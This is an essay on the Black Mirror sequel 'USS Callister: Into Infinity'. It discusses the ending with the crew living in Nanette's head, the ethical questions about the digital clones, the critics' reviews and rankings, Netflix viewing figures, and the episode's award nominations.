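*Black Mirror* had already used this idea in "Black Museum", released on the same day as the first "USS Callister". In that episode, a man lets a company put his comatose wife's mind into his brain. She can feel what he feels and talk to him, but she controls nothing, and he has no privacy. He gets a button to pause her, leaves her paused for months, and finally has her moved into a toy monkey that can say only two phrases. Nanette's arrangement is kinder so far, and her passengers have one another. But they reach her through her phone, so she can cut them off by hanging up.

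Brooker originally planned a farewell between Nanette and the crew in the style of *The Wizard of Oz*, but Haynes proposed leaving the crew in her head. Brooker told TheWrap that he objected, "But we've done that", and "annoyingly" had to concede when Haynes replied that this made it more *Black Mirror*. He compared the ending to that of *The Italian Job*, where a coach hangs over the edge of a cliff, and said it leaves viewers wondering whether the crew are better off than before.

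Haynes was probably right. A clean farewell would have let Nanette leave the people she had just rescued, while the chosen ending makes her responsible for them every day. Jimmi Simpson thought complete freedom would not have felt truthful. Reactor found the scene "surprisingly chummy" and judged that living in Nanette's head is better than constantly outrunning death.

Milioti was less comfortable with it. She asked TV Insider's reporter and others whether anyone would want to live in one room and watch someone else go to the bathroom every day. She also noticed that Nanette does not seem very keen to find a way out for the crew. She told Hatchett the reason could be power, since without the crew Nanette is again an employee whom nobody much respects, or loneliness, because nobody else understands what she has been through.

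Milioti gives almost the same explanations for the cloned Daly. But Nanette did not mean to trap anyone, and Moore spotted notes on her extraction plan under the popcorn. If she ever stopped working on the plan because she liked the company, she would be keeping four people there for her own sake, as the cloned Daly tried to keep her.

At the roundtable, Milioti went further and asked whether her character should "get out of there and then just delete them", so that it could end for them too. She called this "a real quandary" and did not answer it. The quotation about deletion comes from the ScreenRant repost, which is probably faithful, since TV Insider prints another of its quotations, about the cloned Daly as a "loose cannon", in nearly the same words.

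The case for deletion is that the crew may be stuck for as long as Nanette lives, and that most of them once preferred deletion to life under Daly. But they made that choice themselves, when Daly was torturing them. They have since spent months robbing strangers to stay alive, which suggests that they want to go on living. Nanette also doesn't need to guess, because they can call her and tell her.

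## Reviews, rankings, audience and awards

Most critics enjoyed "Into Infinity", but they disagreed about whether it added to the first episode's ideas about digital persons or dropped most of them for a space adventure.

The sequel has a score of 100% on Rotten Tomatoes, based on nine reviews. This overstates the critics' enthusiasm, because the score measures only the share of reviews that were favourable, however mildly. Nick Hilton's review in the Independent counts as favourable, though he gave the episode three stars out of five and wrote that it "feels pointless". Ben Rosenstock gave it five out of five for Vulture but thought it fell slightly short of the original. Alan French of Sunshine State Cineplex gave it 8 out of 10 and suggested that Toby Haynes should direct the next *Star Trek* film.

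### Ideas or adventure

Horror Obsessive argues that the sequel has a wider ethical scope than the first episode. It calls the first a "tightly contained critique" of control and escapism, and reads the second as a story about what comes after survival, when the powerful still decide who may exist freely. Frame Rated's critic had worried about getting more of the same but was pleased that the story goes deeper, pointing to the cloned Daly and the scenes in which clones and originals meet in person. Asyia Iftikhar of Metro called the episode a crowd-pleaser but also found new moral problems in it.

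The reviewer for The Daily Beast was less convinced, though he called the sequel the only reason to watch the season. He thought that Brooker and Haynes "never fully justify this return engagement" because long stretches of the film focus on its own fiction and offer little comment on the present. The A.V. Club's *Black Mirror feels more vital than ever* gave the season a B+ but put the sequel below the original and called it "a pulpy piece of escapism". Its reviewer also suspected that the season's more optimistic episodes had the least impact. Linda Holmes of NPR found the sequel more comic than the first and "not quite as cutting".

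These critics seem to want different things from a sequel. The Daily Beast's reviewer wanted comment on the real world, and the sequel probably does have less of that. Horror Obsessive's reviewer wanted more about digital minds. The sequel has plenty, including a law against copying people and a captain who understands that copying herself is different from moving. Nobody faces these problems today, so a critic looking for satire could reasonably give the film little credit for them.

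The timing of the reviews may also matter. The Daily Beast and The A.V. Club published theirs before the release and didn't reveal the ending; The Daily Beast's reviewer mentioned only a cameo by "a familiar face". But the film's most careful treatment of digital persons comes in the scenes in Daly's garage, which the critics could hardly discuss without spoiling the ending. They had presumably seen those scenes, so their verdicts may be fair, but a reader can't tell what they thought of the argument about copying.

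Horror Obsessive's review is too generous about the ending. It describes the crew as "finally in control of their own fate", but they live in a colleague's head and have to ask her to change the channel.

Other critics liked the film for being an adventure. Film Stories called it a triumph, the funniest *Black Mirror* in some time and probably the best *Star Trek* film since 2009. Den of Geek's reviewer gave it 4.5 out of 5 and described it as "largely a conventional science fiction story", which he found endearing in a series that rarely tells one. He liked that the characters' desires drive the plot, rather than a moral. He also thought the ending was better than the original's in many ways.

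He thought the sequel lacked the first episode's timing. The first episode came out at the height of #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment and assault, when a story about a powerful man who keeps his colleagues as toys hit especially hard. He found the sequel's world "vaguely apolitical" by comparison. This undersells Walton, a technology boss who tries to kill people because their existence could send him to prison. The A.V. Club's reviewer recognized what kind of man Walton was, and opened the review by complaining about the power of "sociopathic billionaires".

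### Too many ideas, and too familiar

Martin Jameson, who gave the episode 7 out of 10 for Sci-Fi Bulletin, thought it a lot of fun but breathless and overcrowded, with complicated rules that the script has to keep repeating. He suspected that having four writers contributed to this. A likelier cause is that Brooker had planned a series and had to fit what was left into 90 minutes. Frame Rated's critic also linked the episode's density to the planned series, but thought a season's worth of ideas left no time to be bored. Film Stories found the story surprisingly tight.

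Jameson also thought the film too close to *Galaxy Quest* to feel original. In that 1999 comedy, the actors from an old space series find themselves on a real spaceship. Other critics enjoyed the obvious resemblance. Den of Geek's reviewer compared finding out that *Black Mirror* could do *Galaxy Quest* twice to discovering that your dog can do your taxes.

A few critics objected to making a sequel at all. Hilton linked it to Hollywood's obsession with sequels. Andy Crump of Salon, in a review excerpted on Rotten Tomatoes, complained that it was unbecoming for such a short show to "salvage itself for spare parts". He was writing about the whole season, which also brings back a character from the 2018 interactive film *Bandersnatch*, but the sequel is the biggest example of the show reusing earlier material.

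Frame Rated's critic argues that some *Black Mirror* ideas could fill a whole series, though he accepts that anthologies depend on new characters and places. He asks how much viewers would have lost if *Severance*, a drama about office workers whose work memories are kept apart from the rest of their lives, had been a single hour of Brooker's show. He seems right that the length should depend on the idea, and this idea had more to explore. A story about what people owe to digital persons who have escaped needs an escape first, which the 2017 episode had already shown.

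### The comparison with "Hotel Reverie"

"Hotel Reverie", the season's third episode, is also about a digital person. Brandy Friday, a film star, agrees to remake an old romance by stepping into a software-generated version of it. There she falls in love with Dorothy Chambers, a digital recreation of the film's long-dead star.

Jameson much preferred it, partly because he likes old films more than games. His more basic problem with "Into Infinity" was that he has never believed digital constructs are conscious, so, he wrote, "I struggle to care". The critics of the first episode had assumed that the clones really suffered, and most reviewers of the sequel did too.

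His doubt would be reasonable about real software, but it seems a weak reason to resist a story that has conscious clones as a premise, just as *Hamlet* has a ghost. It is also hard to reconcile with his praise for the other episode. He was moved by Dorothy's discovery of who she is, "or rather who she isn't", and by the emptiness of it. If no digital construct is conscious, Dorothy feels no emptiness. The clones ought to be easier to believe in than she is, since each has the memories of a living person, while Dorothy is a reconstruction of somebody who died long ago.

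Jameson's other reason is more convincing. He cares about Dorothy because Brandy, a human, loves her, and a human can suffer over something that feels nothing. "Into Infinity" has much less of this human attachment. The original Nanette Cole cares about the clones, but once she is in a coma, a viewer who doubts that the clones have feelings has almost nobody to worry about. The film therefore relies on viewers accepting that the clones can feel, in a way that "Hotel Reverie" does not rely on its own premise.

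Other critics who compared the two episodes mostly focused on plot and pace. The Daily Beast's reviewer called "Hotel Reverie" "nonsensical and intolerable" and the worst of the season, although he thought the technology in both stories followed magical rules. Frame Rated's critic said "Hotel Reverie" lacked the material for its length, a problem the sequel did not have. The A.V. Club's reviewer thought the premise of "Hotel Reverie" fell apart almost at once but still enjoyed the episode.

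### Rankings and viewing figures

Wired ranked "Into Infinity" first among the season's six episodes. IndieWire placed it 16th of the 33 episodes in the whole series, excluding *Bandersnatch*. The Hollywood Reporter, GQ, the Daily Telegraph, Radio Times, Vulture and Entertainment Weekly included *Bandersnatch* in their lists of 34 and generally ranked the sequel below average. Mashable ranked the episodes by dread instead and judged the sequel the ninth least pessimistic.

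Wired ranked the sequel first among only six episodes, which is consistent with a place around the middle of a list of 33. The Daily Beast's reviewer thought little of the other five, and for readers who agree, first place isn't high praise. Not every reviewer would have put the sequel first. The A.V. Club's reviewer told anyone with time for a single episode to watch "Eulogy", in which a lonely man steps into old photographs to remember a former love, and Inverse suggested that "Eulogy" might secretly be the season's best.

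A ranking shows the order of the episodes but not how far apart they are. A critic who ranks an episode 20th may like it nearly as much as the one in 10th place, or may dislike everything below fifth. Opinions can also vary within an outlet, and Vulture's five-star review, by Rosenstock, and its ranking came from different critics. The lists were all published in April 2025, within about a week of the release, so their compilers were comparing a film they had just seen with episodes they had known for up to 13 years. This could have helped or hurt the sequel. Apart from Mashable's, the lists combine acting, plot, ideas and everything else into one number, so a middling rank is very weak evidence about how well the film handles digital personhood.

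Netflix's viewing figures are even less helpful, because they cover the whole season rather than individual episodes. The company divides the total hours watched by the season's running time and calls the result "views", so somebody who watched only "Into Infinity" counts as a fraction of a view. A large total for season seven could mean that many people watched the sequel or that most people stopped after the first episode.

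### Awards

The sequel received five Emmy nominations in 2025, all for craft. The Television Academy's *First Group of 2025 Creative Arts Emmy Winners Announced* (2025) shows that it won none of them. Four of the awards went to *The Penguin*, a crime drama about a Batman villain, and the costume award went to *Andor*. Cristin Milioti won an Emmy that year, but for *The Penguin*, according to NYU Tisch's *2025 Primetime Emmy Winners* (2025).

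The sequel received three more nominations in 2026. BAFTA, the British film and television academy, nominated James MacLachlan and his colleagues for visual effects at its Craft awards. The Art Directors Guild's *30th ADG Awards Nominees Announcement* (2026) lists Miranda Jones for production design. Awards Radar's *61st Cinema Audio Society Awards Given Out* (2026) lists the sequel among the nominees for sound mixing. It lost all three, though the 2017 episode had won two of the same guild awards.

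| Awards | Category | Winner | The 2017 episode in this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmys (Television Academy) | Score | *The Penguin* | Nominated |
| Emmys (Television Academy) | Sound editing | *The Penguin* | Won |
| Emmys (Television Academy) | Sound mixing | *The Penguin* | Not nominated |
| Emmys (Television Academy) | Visual effects in a single episode | *The Penguin* | Not nominated |
| Emmys (Television Academy) | Fantasy or science-fiction costumes | *Andor* | Not nominated |
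| BAFTA Craft | Special, visual and graphic effects | *Andor* | Not nominated |
| Art Directors Guild | Production design, television movie or limited series | *Monster: The Ed Gein Story* | Won |
| Cinema Audio Society | Sound mixing, television movie or limited series | *Adolescence* | Won |

The sequel's weaker Emmy record is not quite comparable with the original's four wins, which included best television movie and best writing, because the original competed as a television movie. In 2025 *Black Mirror* competed as a whole for best limited or anthology series and lost to *Adolescence*, a British drama about a boy accused of murder (Michigan Public, 2025). The sequel was not nominated for the television movie award, which went to *Rebel Ridge*, a Netflix thriller.

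The writing award is a better comparison, because individual episodes could still compete for it. The season's writing nomination went to "Common People", about a couple who cannot afford the rising price of the subscription that keeps the wife alive. Rashida Jones was nominated for acting in the same episode. Emmy voters therefore recognized the sequel for its look and sound, but chose another episode for its script. This fits the view of the critics who saw the sequel mainly as an adventure, although producers choose what to enter and voters were not judging the episodes' philosophy.

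### A third film

Brooker has not ruled out a third film. McCluskey reports that he told Entertainment Weekly there is "unfinished business potentially" and added, "Never say never!" These remarks do not amount to a plan, and reuniting the cast was already difficult for the second film.

Den of Geek's reviewer thought most signs pointed away from a trilogy, since the game is gone, Walton is under arrest and the crew are inside Nanette's head. He still expected Brooker to find a way, given how much fun everyone seemed to be having. The loss of the game and Walton's arrest do close off the old story, but the crew's situation looks more like the start of a new one, since Nanette still has to get them out. Frame Rated's critic expects a third and probably final story, and hopes it will not take another eight years.
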